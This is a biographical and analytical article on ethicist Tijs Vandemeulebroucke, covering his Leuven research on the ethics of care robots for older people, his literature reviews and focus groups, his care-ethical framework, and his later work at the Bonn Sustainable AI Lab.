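# Tijs Vandemeulebroucke: from the ethics of care robots at KU Leuven to sustainable AI at Bonn

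## Training, posts and current role

Tijs Vandemeulebroucke is a Belgian ethicist who studies technology in care and, since 2021, has also studied the environmental and social harms of artificial intelligence (AI). He trained in theology and philosophy at KU Leuven, a Catholic university in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, and wrote his doctorate there on robots in the care of older people. He then moved to the University of Bonn in Germany, where he is a postdoctoral fellow, according to the latest listing, from June 2026.

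Traces of Vandemeulebroucke's interest in sustainable AI appear in his doctoral work. In *Het gebruik van sociaal ondersteunende robots in de zorg voor ouderen*, a Dutch summary of his thesis, he sorted the ethical effects of care robots by whom they affect: the older person, the organisation that wants the robot, or society. His examples of effects on society included the robots' environmental impact. In the same year, Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans (2019) wondered in *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged-Care Settings* whether the ethics of such robots could grow into a global ethics of technology. Both remarks appear in brackets, as illustrations of a wider point, so they are weak evidence of a plan, but they do show where his interests were heading two years before he had a post in which to pursue them.

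### Degrees

All his degrees come from KU Leuven. According to the University of Bonn's *Dr. Tijs Vandemeulebroucke* (2022), he earned a bachelor's in theology and religious studies in 2012 and a master's in the same subject, cum laude, in 2013. He then earned a bachelor's in philosophy in 2014 and a master's in philosophy, magna cum laude, in 2015.

His doctorate, from 2019, is formally in biomedical sciences, with a focus on philosophy and ethics. He wrote the thesis at the Centre for Biomedical Ethics and Law, which belongs to Leuven's Faculty of Medicine, and this helps explain the degree's name. The register of Flemish research (researchportal.be, *Tijs Vandemeulebroucke*) lists evolutionary biology first among his disciplines, but this does not describe his work.

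Theology remained part of his work. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists under his name a 2024 article on what Christian ideas of the human being can contribute to the ethics of care robots.

### The doctorate and its supervisors

The doctoral project ran from January 2016 to November 2019 and began with a demographic problem. researchportal.be's *The Use of Socially Assistive Robots in the Care for Older Adults* cites an estimate that 25.7% of Belgians will be 65 or older by 2050, while professional and family carers become scarcer. Robots are one proposed solution. The thesis dealt with their use in the care of older adults at home or in institutions, including specialised care such as dementia care.

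A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social interaction, for example by talking, reminding or keeping company. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues adopted the definition of the roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who placed it where two older kinds of machine overlap: robots that give physical help without conversing, such as wheelchair robots and mechanical arms, and purely social robots, which interact for the sake of interacting. At the time of the thesis, Belgian care already had some socially assistive robots, including the humanoid models Zora and Pepper.

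Vandemeulebroucke placed his project in care ethics, a tradition that starts from the relationships and circumstances in which people give and receive care. Principlism instead bases medical ethics on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues classed it as a universalist approach, one that works out general rules first and then applies them to the case. They granted that principles can be sensitive to context, but objected that principlist writing on care robots treats the robot as a neutral object to be judged from outside.

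That choice shaped the research, because if moral knowledge comes partly from those circumstances, an ethicist has to ask the people in them. So one line of the project was empirical, with a literature review and focus groups of older Flemish adults. A second was philosophical, with a review of existing arguments and a new ethical framework. A third used the results of both to develop guidance for people deciding whether to use a robot.

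Chris Gastmans, of the Centre for Biomedical Ethics and Law, supervised the thesis, and Bernadette Dierckx de Casterlé, of Leuven's Academic Centre for Nursing and Midwifery, co-supervised it. Their backgrounds in ethics and nursing suited a thesis that combined argument with fieldwork, though how they divided the supervision is not on record. Both co-authored all five articles listed in the thesis summary, one of which was then still unsubmitted. Those articles therefore express the views of at least three people, and readers who want Vandemeulebroucke's views alone have to look to the thesis, which Leuven University Press published in 2019.

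Aleteia's *Robots are coming* (2019), an interview on a Catholic news site, introduced Gastmans as professor of medical ethics at Leuven and a member of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics. He said he presided over the academy's group on robotics and ethics. He said he was neither for nor against robots in principle, and thought they might ease isolation or depression among older people. He also called their growing use "inevitable". His student's thesis gives less support to that idea, because it treats robots as products of history over which older people and carers have some power.

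### The dissertation award

In 2020 Vandemeulebroucke's thesis won a doctoral dissertation award on AI and ethics from Microsoft and the Pontifical Academy for Life. The academy's 2019 volume *Robo-Ethics* had already included a chapter by Vandemeulebroucke and Gastmans on the arguments about care robots.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the academy's president, told Pope Francis about the new prize at a meeting on 13 February 2019, the Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported. Candidates had to have defended their dissertation and completed their doctorate between 1 September 2018 and 30 October 2019. The winner would get €6,000, an invitation to Microsoft's headquarters and a chance to present the thesis at the academy's general assembly in Rome in February 2020. A runner-up would get €4,000.

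It is unclear which of the two prizes Vandemeulebroucke won. The Bonn page lists only the award and the year. The UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights announced that one of its doctoral researchers, Dominique Monlezun, had received the Microsoft award on the last day of the Rome meeting, for a thesis on AI, human rights and the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. The terms provided for a winner and a runner-up, so both accounts can be true, but it would be wrong to call Vandemeulebroucke the sole winner and risky to say he won first prize.

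The Flemish register lists 27 November 2019 as the end of the doctoral project, four weeks after the prize's window closed. This may be the project's administrative end rather than the day of the defence, or the sponsors may have been flexible about the window.

### Posts

His posts overlap between 2019 and 2021, when he worked for three Flemish institutes. The Bonn page gives them as follows.

| Years | Post | Institution |
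|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Doctoral candidate | Centre for Biomedical Ethics and Law, KU Leuven |
| 2019–2021 | Postdoctoral researcher | Centre for Biomedical Ethics and Law, and LUCAS, the Centre for Care Research and Consultancy, both KU Leuven |
| 2020–2021 | Care ethics researcher | Resilient People centre, University Colleges Leuven-Limburg |
| 2021– | Researcher | Sustainable AI Lab, Institute for Science and Ethics, University of Bonn |

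Researchportal.be lists him at LUCAS from 1 January 2020 to 18 July 2021, and as a member of the ethics centre from January 2016 "to today". He may still be affiliated with Leuven, or the entry may not have been updated. He and Gastmans continued to collaborate after his move, as co-authors of a 2023 study of pet robots in dementia care.

In the short period between his doctorate and Bonn, he broadened his work from robots to health technology in general. In 2021 he wrote two reports with Yvonne Denier and Gastmans for a Flemish policy research centre on welfare, public health and the family. The first surveyed existing ethical frameworks for screening and evaluating new health technologies. The second, which Evelyne Mertens also co-wrote, developed a new framework. A third report from that year, written with J. Lemiengre, covered the use of social media in support services for teenagers.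 He also taught a course at Leuven on interdisciplinary research in bioethics.

### The Bonn Sustainable AI Lab

Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology and professor at Bonn, founded the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab in November 2021, so Vandemeulebroucke was there at or very near the start. The lab's *About Sustainable AI* attributes the founding to a gap in research. Many publications covered how AI could serve the United Nations' sustainable development goals, but few scholars had examined the damage AI itself causes, such as carbon emissions, mineral mining and electronic waste.

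The lab's definition of its field follows from that complaint. Sustainable AI covers both the use of AI for sustainability and the environmental and social costs of AI itself. The Sustainable AI Lab calls these two branches "AI for sustainability" and "sustainability of AI", terms that van Wynsberghe had used in the title of a 2021 article. A system that forecasts the effects of climate change belongs to the first branch, while the electricity used to train it, the metals in its chips and the waste from discarded chips belong to the second. The practical reason for separating the two is that the same system can do well in one and badly in the other.

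The lab studies what makes sustainability morally important, how to measure AI's environmental impact, what AI means for later generations, and how public policy can keep the use of AI proportionate. It also connects its principles to the mission of its German research funder, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, to strengthen Germany as a hub for international AI research. There is some tension in that, since a bigger hub presumably uses more of the resources that the lab wants counted. The lab applies its concern to itself in at least one small way, by using dark colours and compressed grey photographs on its website to save energy.

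The Lamarr Institute's *Bonn Sustainable AI Lab at IWE* still used the same two-branch definition to announce a talk about the lab that Thomas Metcalf, another Bonn researcher, gave at a conference in September 2025.

Vandemeulebroucke (2023) also used the division in *AI and Sustainability*, a set of slides for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. He took his general notion of sustainability from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of a United Nations commission, which defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. He added the common three-pillar model of ecological, economic and social sustainability.

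The slides also give the title of his own project under van Wynsberghe, "A Global Care-Ethical Approach to Sustainable AI in Healthcare". He had worked on care ethics and healthcare at Leuven, and sustainable AI is the lab's theme. The word "global" recalls the 2019 question about a global ethics of technology. It also appears in the title of a short 2022 article he wrote with Denier and Gastmans, on the need for a global approach to the ethical evaluation of machine learning in healthcare. Care ethics developed around relationships between people who mostly meet face to face. A global version has to consider people whom a hospital's software affects from far away, such as those who live near a mine or a waste dump.

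Van Wynsberghe had also started out in care robots. Her doctorate at the University of Twente in the Netherlands examined the ethics of robots in healthcare, and the university's *Designing robots with care* describes the resulting framework. Evaluators using it consider the context, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot and its capabilities, and how care values are expressed. She argued that nobody can judge a robot suitable for care in general, because suitability depends on the patient's needs and the setting. She also proposed the "wee-bot", a robot that would relieve nurses of the risky job of testing chemotherapy patients' urine.

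Her insistence on context is close to what Vandemeulebroucke and his supervisors later argued. The founder of the lab he joined had, like him, worked on care robots before turning to sustainable AI. This may well have influenced his move, but that is only a supposition.

### Current role

The best evidence of his current position is his PhilPeople profile, which in June 2026 listed him as a post-doctoral fellow at Bonn. The listing is undated and could be outdated, but the profile seems to be maintained, since its newest entry is a 2026 article in *Philosophy and Technology*, a reply to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster about technology and the extraction of raw materials.

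The 4TU.Federation, an alliance of Dutch technical universities, named Vandemeulebroucke as a speaker from the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab in *AI and Sustainability*, its announcement of a workshop at KU Leuven's Institute of Philosophy on 28 February 2025. The other speakers were Nynke van Uffelen of TU Delft, Lode Lauwaert of KU Leuven and Rosalie Waelen, also of the Bonn lab.

Bonn's page is the weakest of the three on this point. Its entry for the lab reads "2021-Present", but the page is dated February 2022 and lists no publications after that year, so "present" may mean only early 2022. On the combined evidence, he was at the lab in February 2025 and very probably still at the university in mid-2026.

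Vandemeulebroucke continued to work on care after moving to Bonn. His later publications include a 2024 interview study with developers of tracking devices for people with dementia and a 2025 review of the ethics of social media in social care. He had learned to do both kinds of study as a doctoral student.

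## What his reviews and interview studies found

Between 2018 and 2021, Vandemeulebroucke published three literature reviews and a focus-group study on robots in the care of older people. Two of the reviews cover older people's views of the robots, and the third covers ethicists' arguments about them.

### Reviewing data and reviewing arguments

A systematic review is a literature survey with a fixed procedure. The reviewers report which databases they searched, their search terms and their selection rules so that others can check or repeat the search. Most systematic reviews in medicine deal with data, so the reviewers judge how well each study was done and combine the results into a fuller picture than any one study gives.

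A reviewer of moral arguments can show which positions exist, what each one rests on, and where people use the same word to reach different conclusions. But the reviewer can't average the arguments, or treat the number of papers defending a view as evidence that the view is right. In *The use of care robots in aged care* (2018), Vandemeulebroucke, Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans therefore asked which arguments about care robots appear in the argument-based ethics literature, meaning publications that defend moral claims by reasoning, and which concepts those arguments are based on.

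The two reviews also differ in quality control. In *How do older adults experience and perceive socially assistive robots*, a review of qualitative data, Vandemeulebroucke, de Casterlé and Gastmans (2018) had two reviewers independently check each study's methods against a standard checklist. There is no such agreed checklist for moral arguments, so the argument review only required each publication to contain a fully worked-out argument.

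The last of the three, *Older adults' experiences with and perceptions of the use of socially assistive robots* (2021), covers quantitative studies.

| Review | Search | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative evidence (2018) | Five databases, up to January 2016; 1,454 records | 23 publications from 17 studies |
| Ethical arguments (2018) | Seven databases, January 2017; 914 records | 28 publications, from 2002 to 2016 |
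| Quantitative evidence (2021) | Six databases | 23 articles |

### What older people think of the robots

The qualitative review has four themes: the roles a robot might play, interaction with it, its appearance, and ethical issues. Older people had clear opinions, both positive and negative, though some were ambiguous. In a later article, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues drew four moral intuitions from this material. Older people feared that robots would dehumanise society and care, worried about their autonomy and their privacy, and saw the robots as a "necessary evil" given the precarious state of aged care.

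*Socially assistive robots can be useful in providing companionship*, the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's summary for the general public and the source of the 1,454 figure, makes the result sound more favourable than this. Its title lists companionship, chores and safe daily living as things robots are useful for. But the review collected opinions and did not measure outcomes, so it doesn't show that the older people who expect a robot to be good company would be less lonely with one.

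The quantitative studies look more encouraging. According to the 2021 review, older people were relatively open-minded about the robots, felt comfortable with at least some aspects of them and intended to use them in future. They most wanted physical help, even though the robots are defined by their social role.

The quantitative studies hardly touched on ethics, so the fear found in one review and the openness found in the other do not necessarily conflict. If a questionnaire has no question about dehumanised care, the answers cannot show whether people fear it. Vandemeulebroucke and his co-authors thought the figures in their 2021 review could not be fully understood without social context.

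Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues noticed that older people tend to imagine the robot's user as somebody else, usually a person who is isolated or has cognitive impairments. The researchers thought people did this partly to ease their own moral worries. This is another reason to be careful with stated intentions, since someone may approve of care robots in a survey without imagining themselves using one.

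### What ethicists argue

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues sorted the 28 publications by ethical approach. Six were deontological, judging conduct by duties and rights and treating people as ends in themselves. Five were principlist and five care-ethical. Eight assessed robots against a list of goods that care or a good life should include, most often the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's ten human capabilities, such as bodily health, emotions, play and affiliation. (The review's text gives the total for this group as seven but lists eight.) Three publications combined such a list with care ethics, and seven fitted none of the approaches.

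Deception is the clearest case of one concept leading to opposite conclusions. Some robots look like animals or people, and a person with dementia may take a robotic seal for a real one. Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue from duty, hold that we ought to see the world as it is. They think a person who feels cared for by a robot is deluded and loses touch with reality, even if their health benefits. Noel and Amanda Sharkey also argue from rights and duties, but they point out that everyone treats objects as if they were alive, often knowingly. They object only when this has bad consequences.

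Mark Coeckelbergh, who uses the capabilities approach, warns against idealising existing care, which already involves deception. Raffaele Rodogno, one of the seven authors or teams outside the four approaches, compares affection for a robot to feeling for a character in a novel, who the reader knows is fictional. Andreas Matthias disagrees most with the Sparrows, arguing that deception can sometimes increase a user's autonomy, while an explanation of the robot that is too detailed to follow can reduce it.

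Ethicists came closer to agreement on whether robots should replace human carers. Those using deontology, the capabilities approach and care ethics all rejected replacement, and most would accept robots only as tools, though they were less sure that robots would remain tools. Shannon Vallor thought that robots could free carers to care. Jennifer Parks saw a vicious circle in which homes introduce robots because carers are scarce, and the number of carers then keeps falling. Robert Sparrow considered it naive to expect robots merely to assist when care providers are under such economic pressure.

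Some of the better questions in the review concern everyday situations. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper ask whether a robot may coerce an older person into following a regime that would make them more independent later. The Sharkeys suggest that video visits through a robot could ease loneliness but also make relatives feel less guilty about not visiting in person. Marcello Ienca and colleagues would let robot use continue after a person loses the capacity to consent, provided there is a clear therapeutic benefit and no sign of distress.

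The review has several limits. One reviewer screened the publications and discussed the doubtful ones with the other two. They left out book chapters, position papers, ethics codes and anything not in Dutch, French, German or English. They therefore missed any debate in Japanese, although Paro and Aibo, two of the best-known robots in this literature, come from Japan. The field was also small, and five people (Coeckelbergh, the two Sharkeys and the two Sparrows) wrote 11 of the 28 publications.

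The sorting depends on the reviewers' interpretation. They looked for the concepts behind each argument and acknowledged that their focus sometimes differed from the original authors'. They also preferred approaches that start from the particular care setting, which probably affected how they described the others.

### The Flemish focus groups

Vandemeulebroucke complained that this literature took little account of what older people themselves regard as ethical issues. For *The Ethics of Socially Assistive Robots in Aged Care*, Vandemeulebroucke, de Casterle and colleagues (2020) asked 59 of them, all aged 70 or older and living at home in Flanders. They met in nine groups.

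The groups watched a modified version of *Alice Cares*, a documentary in which older people get to know a small talking robot called Alice. They then had a discussion guided by an open-ended list of topics. The researchers used constructivist grounded theory, a method that builds concepts from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis. "Constructivist" means that the researchers acknowledge that they help shape those concepts.

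They analysed the interviews using the Qualitative Analysis Guide of Leuven, which Dierckx de Casterlé and Gastmans had developed with two colleagues. Analysts using it reread the material, summarise it as a narrative and draw up a scheme of its main concepts before they start coding. This makes it harder to take a remark out of context. Vandemeulebroucke had already adapted the guide for the argument review, reading ethics articles as if they were interviews.

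The authors ordered the participants' concerns under three headings:

- robots as part of a wider development of technology and society
- robots as part of the workings of aged care
- robots as things that embody ethical considerations

The findings are ordered roughly from society to care to the robot itself, and most concern society and care. According to Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, participants based their judgements on views they already held about society, care settings and being old. The question of how to strengthen older people's autonomy could then become a question about what autonomy means in a technological society.

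Vandemeulebroucke and his co-authors called the result "normativity in place", meaning that the moral judgements came out of a conversation between particular people at a particular time and place, not from an ethical theory supplied from outside. This is a fair description of a focus group. Nine such conversations can show what sorts of concern exist and how people connect them, but not how common each concern is in Flanders, let alone elsewhere. People who live at home may also judge differently from people in nursing homes.

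The film gives everyone in the room the same example to discuss, which is useful when few of them have met a robot. Viewers can say what they find touching or repellent, and their reasons show what they value in care. But they are reacting to other people's experience, as a film-maker selected and edited it. They don't have to charge the robot or put up with its mistakes, and they can't find out whether they would still be using it after a month.

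Studies with real robots suggest that this matters. In Susanne Frennert's thesis *Older People Meet Robots*, based partly on home trials, what older people said differed from what they did. Participants could not fit robots that made no sense to them into their daily lives, and trying out the robot became a separate activity. In *The role of a socially assistive robot in enabling older adults* (2023), Belgians with mild cognitive impairment used a robot called James for two weeks during the first COVID-19 lockdown and gave interviews afterwards. Two weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off, but these participants could describe their own experience.

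Discussion can also change participants' opinions. When Johansson-Pajala, Thommes and colleagues held focus groups on care robots with older people in Finland, Germany and Sweden, attitudes shifted as the participants talked. The Flemish results are therefore best read as considered first reactions. They are good evidence of what older people want others to consider before a robot arrives, but little can be inferred from them about how older people would live with one.

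### Later studies of care technology

After moving to Bonn, Vandemeulebroucke was the second of five authors on *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023), which analysed interviews with 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Wei Qi Koh, an occupational therapist, led the analysis and had done the interviews in 2021 for a different study, about what helps or hinders the introduction of pet robots. The team sorted the answers using seven ethical domains from an overview that Vandemeulebroucke had written alone.

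The staff worried much less about deception than the ethicists had. Most saw the robots' realistic appearance as an advantage and were content to go along with a resident who believed that a robotic cat was alive. Some used the cat to start conversations with people who otherwise barely spoke. They seldom objected in principle to residents becoming attached to the robots, but they described practical problems. One resident would not let anyone else hold the robot. Another, who could not walk safely alone, kept getting up to fetch milk for it.

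The participants worried more about cost. The robotic seal Paro costs about €6,000, while the simpler Joy for All cats and dogs cost €110 to €130. Several participants wanted each resident to have their own robot, to prevent jealousy and the spread of infection, and only the cheaper models make that realistic. Just two people mentioned privacy, and both dismissed it because they believed that the robots stored no personal information.

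Koh and colleagues concluded that ethicists had overstated deception and potential harm. The interviews only partly support this. Just seven of the 22 participants had used a pet robot with residents, and most seemed to favour the idea. All had watched a five-minute video of the robots beforehand, which raises part of the same problem as the Flemish film. Staff also have an interest in the answer because, as one remarked, comfortable residents make their work easier. No residents were interviewed, though they are the ones who might be deceived.

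His other later projects applied the same methods to subjects other than robots. The 2024 interviews on the ethics of electronic tracking devices were with developers, who make their choices before any nursing home does. The 2022 work on ethical frameworks for health technology and the 2025 review of social media in social care both covered subjects from his Flemish policy reports.

### Comparison with the 2026 review

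A much larger review now makes it possible to check how well the 2018 overview of arguments has held up. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) at the University of Potsdam in Germany analysed 248 publications found through searches in early 2023. They sorted the contents into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions, and divided the opportunities and hazards by whom they affect: people receiving care, those providing it, or society.

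Nearly all the main issues from 2018 recur, including privacy, autonomy, isolation, deception, fair access, responsibility for harm and the meaning of good care. The dispute over deception is no closer to being resolved. Leineweber and colleagues list deception as both a hazard and an unsettled question, because some benefits, such as reduced stress in people with dementia, may depend on some deception.

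Carers and institutions receive much more attention than in the 2018 review. Staff may end up supervising and cleaning machines, or find that managers use the robots to monitor them. A nursing home might attract residents with a robot, or put them off if they take it as a sign of poor care. Other new concerns include robots that reinforce gender stereotypes, voice-operated robots that exclude people with hearing or speech impairments, and a loss of moral skill in a society that hands its caring to machines. Vallor and Parks had already raised a version of the last concern when they asked what would become of the values that people develop through caring.

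The Potsdam list also includes environmental harm, as part of a hazard about ecological and social sustainability. It was not among the ten issues that Vandemeulebroucke and his supervisors drew from their argument review. He had noticed the gap himself by 2021, when he called environmental impact a forgotten issue in a conference abstract, *Using Socially Assistive Robots in Aged Care*.

A heading that appears only in the later review does not prove that the concern is new. The Potsdam team read almost nine times as many publications, included policy documents and book chapters, and deliberately looked for benefits. They also defined an ethical aspect using an extended principlism, the approach that Vandemeulebroucke criticises. It adds explicability to the usual four principles. Explicability is roughly the demand that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.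 The team admits that this definition may have led them to miss discussions of what responsibility or good care means. After the first 25 publications, a single reviewer analysed most of the texts.

Their article cites his 2018 argument review, mainly as an earlier survey with a different purpose, but none of his studies of older people's own views. The omission is understandable in a review of ethical arguments, though it is slightly at odds with their advice to involve the people affected.

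Leineweber and colleagues nevertheless support his quantitative review on one point. They noticed that authors who praise social robots for relieving carers often give examples that involve no social interaction, such as lifting, carrying things or disinfecting door handles. Simpler machines that don't simulate friendship could do many of these jobs, and the older people in the 2021 review mostly wanted physical help.

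## His ethical argument about care robots

If older people mostly want physical help, a care home needs a good reason to buy a robot that talks, and such reasons matter a great deal in Vandemeulebroucke's ethics. In the summary of his dissertation, he argued that using a socially assistive robot is never ethically neutral, because it can drastically change how people think about the care of older people. He also argued that people have some power over the technology, so older people and carers should have a say in whether and how a home uses it.

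### Why the data and the arguments stayed apart

By 2019 researchers had studied what care robots could do, how well they worked and whether older people would accept them. Ethicists had also written a good deal about these robots, but almost none of the ethical publications Vandemeulebroucke reviewed for his thesis used empirical findings.

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues thought this harmed both sides. Researchers who only collect opinions risk relativism, the attitude that anything goes as long as nobody gets hurt. They also struggle to explain their own results. They can't explain why older people picture somebody else as the robot's user, for instance, without thinking about how a society regards its old people.

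The split comes partly from moral theory. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker complained that much moral philosophy treats a person's circumstances as "collateral", meaning facts of no moral interest. Ethicists who work that way have no reason to study those circumstances through methods such as focus groups.

The 2019 article mainly criticizes the work of Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs. They also think the mere idea of using robots shows how undignified aged care already is. The Sparrows complain that planners listen to gerontologists, sociologists and economists instead of older people. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues reply that the Sparrows also disregard older people's views by insisting that everyone should live in the truth.

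This criticism is only partly fair. The Sparrows also call for deliberation, as the article acknowledges, and their argument about the value of truth isn't false just because they held no interviews. Participants in the Flemish focus groups also feared dehumanised care, which is close to what the Sparrows predict. The two sides seem to disagree more about where moral knowledge comes from than about robots.

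### The robot in its social and historical context

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues called their alternative "socio-historical contextualisation". It means asking what kind of society and care organisation, and what ideas about old age, lie behind both the robot and people's reactions to it. They had noticed their focus-group participants doing this, then looked for philosophers whose work could justify it, and chose Walker for ethics, Joan Tronto for care and Andrew Feenberg for technology.

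Walker sees morality as something people work out together, by accounting to one another for their responsibilities. They start from intuitions, a word the 2019 article uses for any moral belief that precedes theory, from a gut reaction to a considered judgement. Ideology shapes intuitions, so people need to voice them to others of equal standing, who can challenge them. If this goes well, they reach a "moral equilibrium", a coherent set of shared judgements. John Rawls had already described how a person might balance intuitions against principles, and Walker wants people to do this balancing with one another too.

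Tronto adds that for most of Western history slaves, servants and women did the caring, largely out of public view, and that societies that admire independence and reason still undervalue work they associate with need and emotion. If Tronto is right, the shortage of carers has causes besides demography. She wants to make care a matter for democratic politics, with special arrangements so that ill, old and disabled people can be heard.

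Feenberg rejects two common views of technology. According to the instrumental view, a tool is neutral and only the user's purpose matters. According to the substantive view, technology is a force that reorganises life by its own logic. Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues followed Feenberg in calling both views deterministic, since under either one society has no say in how technology develops. Technological determinism holds that technology advances along a single path and that social institutions can only adapt to it. Feenberg answers that technical facts alone never determine what a device will be. A talking robot needs a microphone, a speaker and software, but engineering cannot determine whether a care robot should talk.

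The argument that technology is not neutral follows from this. People build their values into a device when they decide what it should do, and the device then affects how its users live and what they think about. Prenatal genetic testing, one of the article's examples, gave couples new decisions to make, including whether they may choose not to act on the result. A companion robot might similarly change what residents and staff count as company.

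When Vandemeulebroucke and his co-authors call robots "never neutral", they mean that robots change the standards by which people judge them. This goes further than saying that robots have moral consequences, which hardly anyone would dispute, and their evidence for it is thin. They mention that Paro, the robotic seal, has helped people with cognitive impairments start conversations with each other, but this change in behaviour doesn't show that anyone's idea of good care has changed. In a more recent study, *Living with a robot at home*, robots were not passive tools, and what they could do depended on users, carers, infrastructure and organisations. That is good evidence that context affects what robots do, but weaker evidence that robots change people's moral standards.

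The ambitious claim also creates a problem for the paper's method. If it is true, a home that evaluates its robot after five years will use standards that the robot helped to form. Contented residents may have found a new kind of company, or they may have stopped expecting visitors. The continuous evaluation the paper recommends would help a home notice such a change, but not decide whether it was for the better.

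### From discussion to use

Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues turned their framework into a decision-making process they called "rudimentary". It treats the intuitions of older people and carers as a source of knowledge. Both groups then meet managers, policymakers and developers in "democratic spaces" within the care setting, where everyone explains why they do or don't want the robot and together they settle who is responsible for what.

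Whatever they agree on should then shape the robot or how the home uses it, a step Feenberg calls concretisation. If residents feel uneasy about a machine that talks, the home could choose one without speech, or switch the speech on only during physiotherapy. It could also refuse the robot and rethink how it values care work, or rethink this while still using robots. The option to refuse is essential, because without it they could only discuss how to adapt.

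### Between romanticism and determinism

In 2021 the same three authors published 21 "ethical orientations" for the use of socially assistive robots. They intended these to avoid two mistakes.

The first mistake is to romanticise care as purely human and forget how much technology it already contains, such as the hoists, call buttons and electronic records that nursing homes have long used. People who forget this see the robot as an intruder and tend to propose rules that are too restrictive. The second mistake is technological determinism, which presents robots as the inevitable next step and the only way to guarantee care. Rules based on that view tend to be too permissive, since they leave little to discuss except how to introduce the robots smoothly.

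To develop the orientations, the authors used their framework to reread the ethical literature and international policy documents alongside their own results. They arranged them by three levels of analysis. Vandemeulebroucke gave examples of the questions that belong to each level in his thesis summary:

| Level | Example questions |
|---|---|
| Individual and relational | How will the robot affect an older person's autonomy and privacy? Can it meet social needs? |
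| Organisational | Why does this care home want a robot? |
| Societal | How do robots affect our view of old age and care? What is their environmental impact? |

The orientations are also either foundational or applied. Foundational orientations prompt critical reflection on robot use itself, while applied orientations support people who must decide about it. This distinction is the main safeguard against the two extremes, because a care home can get practical guidance without treating the robot's arrival as settled, and can question the whole idea without first banning robots. The balance depends on how seriously people take the foundational orientations, since a busy manager could easily skip to the applied ones and end up with a conventional checklist.

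The 2021 article also criticises ethicists who concentrate on design, including Aimee van Wynsberghe, whose lab Vandemeulebroucke joined that year. He and his co-authors valued this work, but thought that a focus on design assumes the device has to exist and hides what happens to people and the environment before it is assembled, mostly outside the West.

### A nursing home short of staff

Suppose a nursing home can't fill its evening shifts, and a supplier offers it a companion robot that chats with residents and plays music. An ethics committee would probably ask what the robot records, whether residents with dementia will think it is alive, and who can consent for them. These are good questions, but the home could answer all of them without discussing whether it should want the robot.

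Vandemeulebroucke's approach starts with the home's motive. According to the thesis summary, the Flemish focus groups wondered whether care or a technological and economic imperative drives the use of robots. In this case, the home wants a robot because it lacks evening staff. But a companion robot can't help anyone to bed, so it may be the wrong machine for the problem. If the home mainly wants residents to ring the bell less often, it should tell them and their families so.

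Care robots can also make carers' own work better or worse. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, argue that the robots should help carers develop their skills and moral virtues and keep a sense of purpose. A robot that takes over the conversation and leaves the evening staff with the washing would do the opposite.

In his 2021 conference abstract, Vandemeulebroucke asked what the routine use of robots to care for older people reveals about a society. For this home, that means asking why so few people want the evening shift and whether better pay would attract more. The article *Social Assistive Robotics* similarly criticizes the field's ethics for dealing mostly with the well-being of individual users.

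The home would then bring together residents, relatives, carers, managers and the supplier. They might agree to try the robot only in the afternoons, with a named carer responsible for it, and spend the rest of the budget on staff, or they might turn the robot down.

The meeting is the weak point of the argument. Residents depend on the home and carers work for its managers, so inviting them won't be enough to give them "equal standing". Residents with advanced dementia may be unable to take part at all, and the 2019 article doesn't explain who should speak for them or how. A single home also can't fix the low status of care work, even if its discussion makes the problem clear.

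### A decision or better questions?

Vandemeulebroucke's approach mostly provides better questions. It does rule some things out, such as buying a robot without consulting the people who will live and work with it, or presenting the purchase as unavoidable. But he expected the democratic spaces to produce a consensus, and the approach has no rule for what a care home should do if they don't, for example if half the residents want the robot and the other half find it degrading.

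A consensus can also be wrong. Suppose everyone at the meeting is happy to let residents with dementia believe that a robotic cat is alive. Vandemeulebroucke would treat this intuition as knowledge, but he would also ask what shaped it, and one answer may be that calm residents make the evening shift easier. Asking this improves on counting opinions, but it doesn't settle whether the deception is wrong, because a convenient intuition can still be correct.

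It would be unfair to fault only Vandemeulebroucke for this. Leineweber and colleagues noted in 2026 that there were no relevant standards for social robots in care, and their much larger review also leaves the weighing to decision-makers.

Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, try to give a more definite answer. They use "social dignity" for the kind of dignity that rises and falls with how others treat a person, and set aside the kind that every human being always has. Social dignity consists of self-respect and the respect that people show each other.

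Their argument starts from the premise that adults normally wash, dress and use the toilet alone. Help from another person with these tasks can feel humiliating, whereas a robot may feel more like a tool. They conclude that robots should take on intimate hygiene and carers should keep the sociable parts of care. The necessary robots didn't exist when they wrote. If a robot could be built to help residents use the toilet, the argument suggests it would be a better purchase for the understaffed home than a companion robot.

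The standard is less decisive outside such tasks, and Felber and colleagues admit that it can't be used to reach a final judgment on all robotic care. They say that people should most likely keep helping residents eat, but later they favor a robot that serves dinner patiently over a nurse who hurries the resident.

Their example of Anna has a similar problem. Anna gives her grandmother a Pepper robot and then visits less often, though the visits are livelier. Felber and colleagues object that we can't use an ethics of human capabilities to judge whether the grandmother is better off. They then find the robot acceptable on grounds of dignity, because it helps to maintain the relationship. But they assume that it helps, which was the difficult question in the case. With that assumption, the robot could be acceptable under the capabilities approach too.

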